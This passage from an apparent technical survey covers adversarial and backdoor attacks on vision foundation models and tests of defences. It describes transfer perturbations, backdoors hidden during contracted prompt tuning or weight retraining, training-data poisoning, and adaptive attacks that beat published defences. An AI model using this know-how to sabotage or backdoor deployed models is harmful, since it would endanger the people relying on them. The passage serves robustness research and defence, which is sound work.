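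An older attack that targets only the summary vector did almost as well, leaving 28.9%, and did better on one of the six test sets. The difference was much larger for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and takes the patch vectors as input. At the same budget, its score for describing images fell from 115.5 to 10.8 when the attack targeted the patch vectors and to 40.9 when it targeted the summary vector. An attacker who doesn't know *g* may therefore target the wrong vectors.

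Mei and colleagues also show why *g* can't simply absorb the damage when its first layer is linear. With *W* for that layer's weight matrix and Δ*z* for the change in the patch vectors, the change that passes on satisfies

‖Δ*z* · *W*‖ ≥ σ_min(*W*) · ‖Δ*z*‖

Here σ_min is the matrix's smallest singular value, the smallest factor by which it stretches any vector. The measured value for LLaVA is 0.597, so at least about 60% of the change's magnitude gets through. This guarantees only that the next component receives a different input. Whether its answer gets worse depends on the rest of *g*.

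### When the encoder has been retrained

Companies often keep training the encoder for their own task, so the attacker's copy no longer matches it. In *Bridging the Task Gap*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects attacks on DenseCLIP, which fine-tunes CLIP for detection. DenseCLIP takes no text when it runs, so it is a closed-set detector. The second score below is the percentage of images for which CLIP itself ranks a correct caption first. The total perturbation budget was 8/255.

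| Attack | Weights needed | Detector's mAP | CLIP's caption matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.0 | 46.2 |
| On CLIP | CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1 |
| On the detector | detector | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| On both at once | both | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| Detector first, then CLIP | both | 5.1 | 0.2 |

The attack that ruined CLIP removed only about 15% of the detector's score, and the attack that ruined the detector barely affected CLIP. Attacking both at once harmed CLIP only slightly more than attacking the detector alone, because the two gradients often point in different directions and the detector's dominates. Liu and colleagues therefore split the 8/255 perturbation budget, using 6/255 on the detector first and then 2/255 on CLIP. This worked on both models and cut the detector's score by 78.8% (another of their tables gives 89.8% for the same setting). The result shows that a single altered image can defeat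 both CLIP and a detector built on it. But the method needs the weights of both models, so it is not a transfer attack, and it doesn't show that an attacker could find such an image using only the public encoder.

Retraining may not be the only reason the attack on CLIP failed to transfer. CLIP matches captions using the summary vector, while a detector needs local features, so an attack on caption matching may leave much of what the detector uses intact. OWL-ViT probably falls between ReCLIP and DenseCLIP. Its image encoder learned from captioned images and then had further training for detection, so the original encoder should be a usable but imperfect surrogate.

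### One pattern for 64 encoders

The attacker may not even know which encoder the target uses. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, built a single universal perturbation, with a budget of 12/255, from a pool of up to 64 CLIP encoders of different sizes and designs. Using all 64 at every step would be slow, so each step uses at most 16. The method gives encoder *i* a priority:

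priority(*i*) = *R*ᵢ + √(2 ln *n* / *n*ᵢ)

*R*ᵢ is a running average of the similarity between the encoder's outputs for clean and altered images, so it is high for encoders that the pattern has not yet fooled. The second term favours encoders that the method has rarely chosen, where *n*ᵢ is the number of times it has chosen encoder *i* and *n* is the total number of choices so far. For example, when *n* is 100, an encoder with *R* = 0.9 that has been chosen 25 times gets a priority of 1.51. An encoder with *R* = 0.2 that has been chosen five times gets 1.56, so the method chooses the second one first.

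Huang and colleagues found that transfer improved as the pool grew from 16 to 32 to 64 encoders, and that the rule for choosing among them was not the main reason the attack succeeded. The same pattern worked across datasets, encoders and four tasks: classification, matching images with text, captioning and answering questions. These tasks do not include detection or segmentation, and the DenseCLIP result is a reason not to assume the pattern would work on them.

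An encoder trained to resist attacks can be a good surrogate. Mei and colleagues built attacks on ordinary CLIP and on FARE, a version of CLIP retrained on adversarial images, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. They then gave the altered images to three captioning systems with other image encoders and scored the captions.

| Attack built on | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
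| No attack | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| FARE | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Small, specific changes can fool ordinary CLIP but have little effect on other encoders. Fooling FARE, a hardened version of CLIP, requires distorting the features more deeply, and that distortion is more likely to affect other models. Publishing a hardened encoder therefore protects the systems that use it but also makes it easier to attack other systems. More sharing doesn't always help attackers, though, since perturbations built on the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL had almost no effect on any other system.

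### From one SAM to another

Meta released SAM in three sizes, which have different encoders but the same decoder design. *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* tests whether attacks built on the smallest, SAM-B, also work on the other two. The attacker tries to alter a photograph so that SAM's mask for it matches the mask the same prompt would give on a different photograph. This is harder than spoiling the mask, because only one outline counts as success.

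The first method pushed the mask towards the target for 100 different clicks. The overlap with the target was 57.6% for those clicks and 47.0% for new ones. The second method moved the encoding of the altered photograph towards that of the target, without using clicks, and raised the overlap to 75.7% on SAM-B, whose weights the attacker had. With the same images, the overlap fell to 26.4% and 22.8% on the two larger models.

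The researchers suspected that the altered image's features were too weak to survive a change of model. To test this, they mixed the altered image with another and checked which one the encoder's output resembled more. The longer the attack ran, the less the output resembled the altered image. They therefore added a term to the attack that favors outputs resembling the altered image when it is mixed with random crops of the original photograph. This raised the overlap to 30.9% on SAM-L and 26.6% on SAM-H at a budget of 8/255, and to 41.7% and 35.2% at 16/255.

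Even these figures somewhat overstate the transfer, because two unrelated masks from the same prompt can overlap by chance, and the paper gives no figure for unaltered images. Making SAM produce a chosen outline is therefore still unreliable for an attacker who lacks its exact weights. Attacks that only spoil the mask transfer more easily, at least between closely related models. The universal perturbation that Wang and colleagues trained on SAM 3 worked equally well on SAM 3.1.

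### From SAM to the models built on it

Many specialised segmentation models start from SAM. Their developers keep its encoder, train small additions to it on their own images, and train a new decoder. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked whether an attacker with access only to the public SAM could fool such models without knowing their task or training data.

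The difficulty is that training changes the gradients the attacker needs. The gradient for a pixel is a product of one factor per layer, by the chain rule, so small changes in every layer build up. In a network with 12 layers, shifting each factor by 5% can shift the product by 80%. An attack that follows SAM's own gradient exactly may thus follow the wrong one for the descendant. Xia and colleagues prepared for this in two ways:

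1. They trained a starting perturbation on 20,000 ordinary photographs, so that it already fooled SAM's encoder on most images and needed only a few steps to adapt to a new one.
2. During the attack, they added random amounts of each earlier layer's error to the final layer's error. The perturbation then has to work under many slightly different gradients, one of which may resemble the descendant's.

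The table compares this method (GRAT) with a standard ten-step attack on SAM's encoder, both with a budget of 10/255. Dice, which is similar to IoU, measures the overlap between predicted and true organs in CT scans. The shadow error averages the error rates on shadow and non-shadow pixels, so guessing would give about 50%. The structure score compares the shapes of the predicted and true masks, and the best score is 1.

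| Model built on SAM | Measure | No attack | Standard attack | GRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs in CT scans | Dice (%) | 81.9 | 40.8 | 5.2 |
| Shadows | error (%) | 1.4 | 4.3 | 12.5 |
| Camouflaged animals | structure score | 0.883 | 0.372 | 0.360 |

The standard attack already worked well on camouflaged animals, whose pictures resemble SAM's training photographs. GRAT helped most on CT scans, which look very different from those photographs. Most of that gain came from the added randomness, which lowered Dice to 6.3% even without the special starting point. The shadow model was the most resistant. Its error rose to 12.5%, nine times the normal rate, but most pixels were still correct. Combining GRAT with another attack raised the error to 34.0%.

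These models lost far more than the DenseCLIP detector did, possibly because their makers adapted SAM with small additions that leave most of its original encoder in place.

*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a region of harmful perturbations instead of a single one. The attack optimises four altered versions of the image as the corners of a region, and any weighted average of them also stays within the perturbation budget. The loss rewards damage at random points between the corners and a large volume, which keeps the corners from collapsing onto one spot. The attack uses four such regions and picks a random point from them. A point in the middle of a large harmful region should be more likely to stay harmful when the model changes slightly.

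The method also pulls the encodings of unusual pictures, such as satellite images, towards the average encoding of 40 of SAM's training images, so that these pictures don't mislead the search. At a budget of 10 levels, it cut the share of roads that a SAM-based mapping model found from 67.9% to 20.0%, while GRAT cut it to 23.0%. On shadows, it raised the error to 13.2%, compared with 12.0% for GRAT. These gains over GRAT are modest, and most of the harm comes from the encoder that all these models share.

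### How errors pass through Grounded SAM

Qin and colleagues also attacked Grounded SAM, which chains Grounding DINO and SAM in the same way as LangSAM. SAM never receives the user's phrase, so it has no way of checking the detector's choice. The outcome depends on which model fails:

| Failure | What SAM receives | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the object | no box | no mask |
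| The detector reports an absent object | a box around something else | an outline of that thing under the wrong name |
| The detector boxes only a patch on a person's shirt | a small box | the patch's outline, labelled "person" |
| The detector picks the wrong name | a correct box | a good outline under the wrong name |
| Only SAM fails | a correct box | a bad outline under the right name |

SAM can't recover an object that the detector missed, because it receives no prompt for that object. It can make a false detection more convincing, since a neat outline looks like confirmation. A ruined mask is the mildest of these failures if the system can fall back on the detector's box. But if the system ranks results only by the detector's text-match score, a ruined mask doesn't lower the result's confidence.

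Losses in the detector and SAM also compound. Hypothetically, if the detector boxes 80 of 100 objects correctly and SAM outlines 90% of those well, the result is 72 good masks. If an attack lowers the two rates to 60% and 50%, only 30 remain. But an attacker can remove a mask by attacking the detector alone, since an object whose score falls below the threshold gets no mask, and both models' weights are public.

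Qin and colleagues built a perturbation using only SAM's encoder. It lowered Grounded SAM's mAP from 51.3 to 28.9 on SegInW, a varied collection of segmentation datasets. GRAT lowered it to 32.8, and Attack-SAM, which uses the whole of SAM, lowered it only to 46.4. Grounded SAM's detector and SAM both received the altered image, and Qin and colleagues did not measure the two models' errors separately.

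Most of the loss probably came from SAM. The chain's score fell by 44%, whereas the transferred perturbations in the survey, which had about the same budget, lowered Grounding DINO's score by 6% to 9%. This comparison is rough because the datasets and attacks differ. Giving the altered image to one model and the clean image to the other, then swapping them, would show how much each model contributes to the loss. Jankowski and colleagues ran roughly half of this test. They kept the detector's box fixed and attacked only SAM, which left almost none of the original mask.

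## Can a model be sabotaged while it is being adapted?

A contractor who adapts a public detector to a customer's needs can hide a backdoor in it. The adapted detector works better than the original on ordinary pictures but fails when a small pattern, called the trigger, appears on an object. Raj and Arora did this to Grounding DINO and GLIP without changing any of the original weights. Other researchers have planted backdoors in SAM 2 by retraining parts of it.

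### Adapting a frozen model

Grounding DINO does poorly on some specialised images, scoring only 15.1 mAP on one set of aerial drone photographs. Its user could fine-tune it, training its weights further on new images. Prompt tuning instead keeps the weights frozen and trains only a few extra vectors, called learned tokens, which the model processes alongside the image and the words. In Raj and Arora's experiments, prompt tuning trained about 0.2 million parameters, while two versions of fine-tuning trained 21 million and 36 million.

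Raj and Arora suppose that a user has a few hundred labelled images and hires someone else to tune a model on them. The contractor has the public weights, the user's images and full control of the training. If the user tests the tuned model on ordinary images, it will seem to work well.

### How TrAP plants a trigger

Trigger-Aware Prompt tuning (TrAP) adds 50 learned tokens to the image patches at every layer of the image encoder, and four learned tokens before each class name in the text branch. A small network also computes a vector from the image's features and adds it to those four tokens, so a trigger in the image can affect the text side of the comparison too.

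Training minimises the sum of two losses:

*L*(θ, δ) = *L*_clean(θ) + λ · *L*_poisoned(θ, δ)

Here θ stands for the tokens and the small network, δ is the trigger's pixels, and λ is set to 1. The first term is Grounding DINO's usual training loss on unaltered images. The second is the same loss on images with the trigger and false annotations. To cause wrong labels, the contractor chooses a target class, such as "bus", puts the trigger on every object of another class, and annotates those objects as buses. To make buses disappear, the contractor puts the trigger on every bus and deletes the bus's annotation.

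A small trigger gives a weak gradient, so TrAP starts with a large trigger and then shrinks it. For the first ten of 15 passes through the data, the trigger is 20% as wide and high as the object's box. For the last five, it is 10% as wide and high, which is 1% of the box's area. On a dataset of road vehicles, the attack succeeded 79% of the time with this schedule, compared with 75% for a small trigger throughout. The gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 75% for the shrinking trigger as well.

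### Wrong labels

Raj and Arora tested the attack on six small datasets. The success rate is the share of triggered objects that the detector boxes as the target class with a score above 0.5. "Text" and "image" mean that the attacker tuned only that branch. The mAP columns are for TrAP, which tunes both branches.

| Dataset (target class) | Training images | mAP before tuning | mAP after, clean images | mAP after, with trigger | Success (%): text | Success (%): image | Success (%): both |
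|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles (bus) | 878 | 61.5 | 64.9 | 15.2 | 8 | 64 | 79 |
| Aquarium (jellyfish) | 448 | 28.3 | 48.0 | 17.3 | 7 | 82 | 88 |
| Aerial Drone (car) | 52 | 15.1 | 46.0 | 9.6 | 28 | 63 | 83 |
| Shellfish (lobster) | 406 | 48.9 | 58.5 | 16.5 | 15 | 45 | 75 |
| Thermal (person) | 142 | 54.2 | 78.2 | 55.0 | 33 | 26 | 92 |
| Mushrooms (chanterelle) | 41 | 65.8 | 90.2 | 82.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

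Tuning both branches improved clean accuracy on every dataset and gave the strongest attack or tied for it. Tuning the image branch alone gave similar clean accuracy but a weaker attack on five datasets. Tuning the text branch alone mostly failed to plant the backdoor, although it works well for adaptation without an attack. When Raj and Arora tuned on Vehicles this way, text tokens reached 66.8 mAP and image tokens 64.0. Their explanation is that class meanings come from the text, while the trigger is in the image.

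The Vehicles, Aquarium and Shellfish results are the most reliable because each dataset has more than 100 test images. Mushrooms has five, and in one example the detector called another mushroom a chanterelle even without the trigger. Thermal contains only dogs and people, and the trigger was applied only to the dogs, so the AP for people helped keep the mean up.

In the main experiments, the attack made the detector mislabel or miss objects. In a supplementary test on Vehicles, it also made the detector report objects that weren't there. Raj and Arora placed the trigger at random locations and trained the detector to report a bus at each one, which it did for 94.4% of the triggers.

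### When a 100% success rate means little

For disappearance, Raj and Arora count a success when the detector does not find a triggered object with a score above 0.5. By this measure nearly every attack was perfect. All three ways of tuning scored 100% on all six datasets, except that TrAP scored 90% on Aerial Drone. The AP of the target class gives a very different picture:

| Dataset | Before tuning | Text only: clean → trigger | Image only: clean → trigger | Both: clean → trigger |
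|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 78.5 | 78.6 → 78.6 | 84.5 → 3.9 | 83.5 → 6.8 |
| Aquarium | 27.5 | 30.3 → 29.4 | 54.6 → 12.4 | 51.4 → 3.6 |
| Aerial Drone | 25.1 | 17.5 → 17.5 | 31.5 → 18.2 | 39.8 → 35.2 |
| Shellfish | 36.1 | 47.5 → 47.5 | 58.0 → 3.5 | 58.4 → 6.9 |
| Thermal | 42.7 | 55.3 → 55.8 | 63.2 → 59.1 | 63.9 → 24.6 |
| Mushrooms | 51.0 | 61.7 → 78.9 | 78.7 → 8.5 | 80.4 → 26.3 |

With text-only tuning, the trigger changed almost nothing, yet the attack success rate was 100%. Raj and Arora explain that a detector can get this score by missing the target class everywhere. In an invented test with 100 buses, a detector that finds 90 without the trigger and none with it scores 100%, and the trigger has hidden 90 buses. A detector that finds none in either case also scores 100%, although the trigger has hidden nothing.

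Raj and Arora therefore call an attack successful only if the trigger at least halves the AP of the target class and the AP on clean images is higher than before tuning. By this rule, TrAP succeeded on five datasets, image-only tuning on four and text-only tuning on none. Image-only tuning hid objects more thoroughly than TrAP on Vehicles, Shellfish and Mushrooms, so the case for tuning both branches is weaker for hiding objects than for causing wrong labels.

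The stricter rule can still fail to catch a detector that has stopped reporting the class, because low scores alone do not reduce AP. Text-only tuning kept an AP of 78.6 on Vehicles, but in the paper's example image that detector missed the bus even without a trigger. A better measure would count the misses with and without the trigger at the same threshold and report the difference.

### The same attack on GLIP

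For GLIP, TrAP replaces the text tokens with learned offsets that it adds to the text encoder's output. The last column gives the AP of the target class in the disappearance attack.

| Dataset | mAP before tuning | mAP after TrAP, clean images | Wrong label, success (%): text | Wrong label, success (%): image | Wrong label, success (%): both | Disappearance with TrAP: clean → trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
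| Vehicles | 56.7 | 62.2 | 77 | 90 | 89 | 71.7 → 0 |
| Aquarium | 19.7 | 50.9 | 79 | 94 | 96 | 54.0 → 0 |
| Aerial Drone | 13.3 | 21.6 | 80 | 71 | 77 | 4.5 → 5.0 |
| Shellfish | 28.6 | 53.9 | 63 | 85 | 84 | 43.8 → 0 |
| Thermal | 48.5 | 75.8 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 63.5 → 3.0 |
| Mushrooms | 39.7 | 83.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 63.5 → 0 |

Tuning one branch was often enough. Image-only tuning matched TrAP on the three larger datasets, and text-only tuning worked far better than it had on Grounding DINO. On Aerial Drone, the disappearance attack mostly broke the detector, which had an AP of 24.8 for cars before tuning. Results on the two smallest datasets are again unreliable, and another table in the paper gives a clean mAP of 38.4 for Aerial Drone and 90.2 for Mushrooms.

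### Backdoors in segmentation models

*A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) describes BadSAM, a backdoor attack on the first SAM. The most detailed results are for SAM 2, from Zhang, Sun and colleagues' *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (2025). The prompts in the title are the user's clicks, boxes and masks. The attacker retrains a public model's weights, rather than tuning tokens, and publishes the result for others to download.

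The usual recipe for a backdoor is to add a trigger to some training images, falsify their annotations and train as normal. On SAM 2 it made at most 4% of masks disappear. The gradients from clean and triggered frames pointed in similar directions, so the image encoder did not learn to tell the two apart. The researchers' method, BadVSFM, separates them in two stages:

1. Train only the image encoder, pulling the encoding of every triggered frame towards that of one chosen image, while keeping clean frames close to their normal encodings.
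2. Train only the mask decoder to return an empty mask for triggered frames, whatever the prompt, and normal masks for clean frames.

The table shows results on DAVIS. The attacker added a trigger, a faint square of random texture, to 5% of the training data. Success is the share of triggered frames for which the model outputs an empty mask.

| Prompt | mIoU on clean video: no backdoor → BadVSFM | J&F on clean video: no backdoor → BadVSFM | Success (%): usual recipe | Success (%): BadVSFM |
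|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 64.2 → 59.6 | 52.6 → 41.1 | 3.4 | 95.3 |
| Box | 90.2 → 84.6 | 72.9 → 58.3 | 0.0 | 94.1 |
| Mask | 90.9 → 89.5 | 74.0 → 64.3 | 0.0 | 66.1 |

A mask prompt gives the model the object's outline in the first frame, which makes an empty result harder to force. The paper describes the loss of clean accuracy as small, but mainly compared with models that carry other backdoors. J&F was 10 to 15 points lower than for a model with no backdoor, enough for a careful user to notice. TrAP is harder to catch by checking accuracy because it makes the detector more accurate.

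The trigger can also look like part of the scene. When the researchers inserted a generated leaf, traffic cone or baseball into the frames, the attack's success rate with click prompts was 91% to 94%. A real traffic cone might set off the backdoor by accident, which could expose it.

An attacker may not need access to the model. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can only slip altered images and masks into the training data, and who designs the trigger on a substitute model. In tests with SAM on pictures of chemistry equipment, the triggers distorted masks in 91.3% of cases, erased them in 90.8% and created false ones in 91.7%.

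### How this differs from fooling an untouched model

An attacker has to find an existing weakness to fool an untouched detector, but needs access only once, during training, to plant a backdoor. Afterwards, anyone with a copy of the trigger can use it without access to the model or any computation. The trigger can also be smaller than the patches used against untouched detectors. TrAP's trigger covers 1% of the object's box, while the patches that hid people from an unmodified Grounding DINO were half as wide as the person.

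The distinction is less clear for TrAP, because it optimises the trigger's pixels as a patch attack would. Raj and Arora do not report how well the finished trigger works on the original detector. When they used a checkerboard as the trigger on Vehicles, the attack still succeeded 48% of the time, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the tuned tokens.

In *IAG*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the two threats directly, using vision-language models that box whatever object the user describes. They retrained the models together with a generator that turns the attacker's description of any object in the picture into a faint pattern. When the pattern is present, the model boxes the attacker's object instead of the user's. On RefCOCO, this worked in 66.9% of cases with InternVL, and accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.3% to 89.5%. Projected gradient descent against the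 untouched model, with a budget of 8/255, succeeded in 5.4% of cases. The true gap is probably smaller, because each of the 50 steps was only a fiftieth of the budget, so a pixel could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction.

### Defences against backdoors

Retraining the tokens makes little sense as a defence for a user who has hired someone else to train them, so Raj and Arora tested defences that work while the detector is running. These are the results on Vehicles, where the trigger turns other objects into buses:

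| Defence | mAP, clean images | mAP, with trigger | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 15.1 | 79 |
| Blank out 10% of image patches at random | 61.9 | 14.4 | 79 |
| Blank out 50% | 43.9 | 9.4 | 63 |
| Type "buses" instead of "bus" | 64.0 | 24.3 | 71 |
| Type "omnibus" | 63.5 | 30.3 | 49 |
| Type "a bus" | 62.9 | 29.4 | 4 |

Adding the word "a" nearly eliminated the false buses and lowered clean accuracy by two points, so free-text labels can help a defender here. But mAP with the trigger was still less than half its clean value, so the detector still handled the triggered objects badly. Raj and Arora suspect that the tokens had fitted the exact word "bus", and that an attacker could train on several wordings. They also tried PAD, a defence that finds and masks suspicious patches, against the checkerboard. It often masked the object instead, and the attack's success rate rose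 from 48% to 50%.

A user can always delete the tokens and go back to the public model, but then loses the improvement from tuning. Tuning in-house avoids the problem, and Raj and Arora needed only one graphics card for it.

Backdoors in the weights have proved hard to remove. Researchers tested the BadVSFM backdoor against retraining on clean data, channel pruning, and three methods that look for unusual inputs or internal signals. With click prompts, its success rate was 93.0% before these defences and between 91.5% and 98.2% after them. Li and colleagues found that JPEG compression weakened their backdoor the most on RefCOCO, but it lowered clean accuracy from 89.5% to 75.0% while reducing the attack's success only from 66.9% to 58.3%. The six defences in *Poisoning the Pixels* also gave little protection, though they were tested on ordinary segmentation models, not on SAM.

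A buyer could instead scan a model before using it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes ODSCAN, a scanner from a US intelligence research programme. It searches for a patch that makes a detector confuse one class with another, and treats a patch that works well enough as a sign of a backdoor. On 594 closed-set detectors, about half of them with backdoors, its average accuracy was 94%. False alarms are a risk because ordinary adversarial patches can fool clean detectors more than half the time. An open-vocabulary detector has no fixed list of classes to check, but a buyer could scan a tuned copy for only the class names they plan to use.

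## Which defences have been tried, and do they hold?

Most published defences for these models have not been tested against a strong attack designed to beat them, and none has yet held up against one. Researchers have retrained SAM and SAM 3, queried SAM 3 in several wordings, and filtered the models' inputs and outputs. The only defences that appear to have been tested on open-vocabulary detectors are Defense-Prefix, which defends against attacks that use written words, and a few against backdoors.

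### Why the attacker must know the defence

Suppose a defence *D* cleans up each image before a model *f* processes it. A tester can attack the combination in two ways:

- Fixed attack: find the δ that maximises *L*(*f*(*x* + δ)), then run *f*(*D*(*x* + δ)).
- Adaptive attack: find the δ that maximises *L*(*f*(*D*(*x* + δ))).

A fixed attack computes the perturbation δ on the undefended model, so a defence can pass the test just by disturbing that one pattern. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an adaptive attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. That is a fair assumption here, since anyone can look up a published defence.

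Testing a defence against a fixed patch and against one adapted to the defence can give very different results. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patch that fooled vision-language models for infrared images 94.33% of the time. Retraining the model on images containing the patch cut the success rate to 15.33%, but optimising the patch again against the retrained model raised it to 78.00%. The defence therefore reduced the attack's success rate by about five-sixths in the fixed test, but by only about one-sixth in the adaptive test.

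A defence is only as good as the model's lowest score under any known attack, because an attacker can still use older perturbations. If an adaptive attack does less harm than an older one, its optimisation probably stopped too early, and its result is no evidence that the defence works.

### Tuning SAM on attacked images

The standard way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the model at every step and teaches it to answer correctly anyway:

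minimise over θ the sum over images of max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), with the maximum taken over δ within the budget

Adversarial training with ten steps of PGD needs eleven passes through the model for each update instead of one, which is a lot of computation for a model as large as SAM. It also tends to protect only against attacks like those used in training. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on detectors for self-driving cars, tested two adversarially trained detectors on a kind of perturbation that was new to both. One had also been trained on the wrong class of object, people instead of stop signs, and it did noticeably worse than the other. An open-vocabulary detector has no complete list of classes, so adversarial training can't cover them all.

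Long and colleagues made the training cheaper by changing only 512 numbers in SAM. They took the convolutional layers at the end of the image encoder, which hold about 600,000 of SAM's 94 million parameters, and split each weight matrix *W* by singular value decomposition:

*W* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ · *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ

Each pair *u*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ is a direction in which the layer transforms its input, and the singular value *p*ᵢ sets the strength of that direction. Long and colleagues kept the directions fixed and trained only the singular values, using attacked images from PASCAL VOC. Their loss raises the predicted values of pixels on the true object toward a positive target, which is roughly the reverse of Attack-SAM.

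The table shows mIoU in per cent before and after tuning. The first three columns are for images attacked at 16/255.

| Test images | Shared-channel attack | Click attack | Box attack | Clean images, click | Clean images, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 6.4 → 35.0 | 29.5 → 50.8 | 16.9 → 39.5 | 53.5 → 71.3 | 87.1 → 80.9 |
| COCO | 5.9 → 29.6 | 26.9 → 47.1 | 11.7 → 37.2 | 38.1 → 54.8 | 78.8 → 64.2 |
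| SA-1B | 8.1 → 36.0 | 23.7 → 52.2 | 17.2 → 41.5 | 32.0 → 28.7 | 94.0 → 74.0 |

Tuning recovered 20 to 30 points under attack, but some of that gain may not come from resistance to noise. On VOC and COCO, the tuned model also scored about 17 points higher on clean images when prompted with clicks, probably because it learned from VOC's annotations to outline the whole object when a click could also mean a part. Learning this would raise its score on attacked images too. SA-1B gives better evidence of resistance to noise, since accuracy under attack rose there even though accuracy on clean images fell.

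Tuning lowers clean-image scores most for users who draw boxes. On SA-1B, they lose 20 points on clean images and gain about 28 under the shared-channel attack, so the tuned model does better on average only if attackers have altered more than about 42% of the images. On VOC, the threshold is about 18%. Both estimates are rough because the paper doesn't report attacked scores separately for each type of prompt.

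Tuning more parameters was no better. MedSAM, which retrains almost the whole model, scored 8.6% with boxes on clean SA-1B images. SAM-LoRA, which tunes 144,000 parameters, resisted the click and box attacks on SA-1B slightly better than the 512-value version did, but its clean score with boxes was 58.0%.

Long and colleagues do not report any attack optimised against the tuned model. Their defence leaves nearly all of the encoder unchanged, and gradients are as easy to compute as before, so an attacker could rerun the same optimisation on the tuned model. They also did not try the prompt-free attack by Croce and Hein, which had cut SAM's mIoU with click prompts by almost three-quarters at a budget 16 times smaller. Until someone runs both attacks, the scores under attack given above are best treated as upper limits.

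*ASAM* (Li, Xiao and Tang, 2024) also tunes SAM on adversarial examples, but to make it more accurate rather than more robust. It uses an image generator to alter SA-1B images so that they still look natural but SAM segments them poorly, then trains on the altered images. The tuned model is slightly more accurate on clean images, whereas tuning SAM on ordinary PGD images for comparison sharply reduced its clean accuracy. The main results include no attacks, so the paper gives no reason to expect the tuned model to withstand an attacker.

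### Hardened image encoders

Since so many attacks work by corrupting the image encoder, a defender could harden the encoder and keep the rest of the model. Researchers have done this for CLIP. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes two methods: TeCoA, which trains CLIP to match attacked images with the right text, and Robust CLIP, which uses no labels and produced the FARE encoder mentioned earlier. The second solves the problem

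minimise over φ the sum over images of max ‖φ(*x* + δ) − φ₀(*x*)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the hardened one. The inner maximum is almost the same as Croce and Hein's attack on SAM, so the method trains the encoder against that kind of attack. It also keeps the vectors for clean images close to the original ones, which lets components built on the old encoder work with the new one.

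Tests of these encoders cover classification, captioning and question answering, but none seems to cover open-vocabulary detection or promptable segmentation. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that hardening CLIP on a classification dataset weakens the encoder in general and makes its robustness carry over less well to other tasks.

A hardened CLIP encoder would not directly help Grounding DINO or SAM, because their image encoders don't come from CLIP. OWL-ViT might benefit, but a defender would have to harden the finished detector or repeat its detection training starting from the hardened encoder. The same hardening method could be applied to SAM's encoder without prompts or masks, so the lack of a published test is surprising.

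### Asking SAM 3 in several wordings

If an attack depends on the exact phrase, rephrasing the query might recover the object. Wang and colleagues tested this defence against their own attack on SAM 3, Universal Concept Disruption. For a phrase such as "dog", they also queried "a photo of dog", "all dog" and "the visible dog". They merged overlapping masks and kept a mask only if its average score over the matching queries was above the usual threshold of 0.5.

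This defence reduced mask AP on clean images from 59.43 to 16.55, and the attack reduced it further to 2.03. The attack removed fewer points than it did without the defence (14.5 against 40.7), but only because the clean score was already so low. As a share of the clean score, the loss rose from 68% to 88%.

Averaging the scores across queries may explain much of the failure. Suppose, for illustration, that a real dog scores 0.9 for "dog" and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the other three phrases. The average is 0.475, so the combined system misses a dog that the word "dog" alone would have found easily. The problem is worse in SAM 3, where an odd phrase can lower the presence score and therefore the score of every mask. Keeping the highest of the four scores would avoid this problem, but it would also accept every false detection that any of the phrases produced.

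Nobody seems to have tried that version, and Wang and colleagues did not rebuild their attack against the averaged one. There is little reason to expect rewording alone to hold, since an attacker who knew the four templates could train on all of them. Rewording worked better on a Grounding DINO model with a planted backdoor, but that attacker had trained on a single word.

### Retuning the head of SAM 3

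Wang and colleagues also retrained the part of SAM 3 that their attack targets most directly. They froze the image and text encoders and tuned only the grounding head, which proposes and scores the masks, and the layers that compute the presence score. They trained on both clean images and images carrying their perturbation, and included phrases for absent objects so that the model could not succeed by raising every score.

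| Model | Images | Mask AP | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | clean | 59.43 | 50.32 |
| Original | original perturbation | 18.73 | 20.49 |
| Tuned head | clean | 60.62 | 48.90 |
| Tuned head | original perturbation | 20.84 | 17.21 |
| Tuned head | perturbation rebuilt against it | 32.28 | 22.71 |

Accuracy on clean images barely changed, unlike when several wordings were used. But the head learned very little about the perturbation in its own training data. Under the old attack, mask AP rose by about two points, while cgF1, which also penalises false detections, fell by three.

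The rebuilt perturbation did less harm than the old one, which should not happen with a well-optimised attack, since an attacker could start from the old perturbation and improve on it. The new one was probably optimised for only about 200 updates, like the original, and may have settled on a poor pattern. The score of 32.28 under the new perturbation therefore overstates the tuned model's robustness. The model scores only 20.84 under the old one, and a longer adaptive attack might lower that further.

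The gain was most likely small because the image encoder was frozen, and most of the attack's strength comes from corrupting that encoder's output. The head then had to find the object in damaged features, which apparently retained little useful information. Hardening the encoder would address the damage at its source but take much more compute to train.

### Filtering, corrupting and pruning

Wang and colleagues built a video filter for SAM 3 to reject objects that appear or change suddenly. It keeps an object in a frame only if the median of its scores over the last few frames is above a threshold and its mask overlaps enough with the last accepted mask.

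They tested it on their clips with altered opening frames, again scoring only the clean frames that followed. The figures are mask AP.

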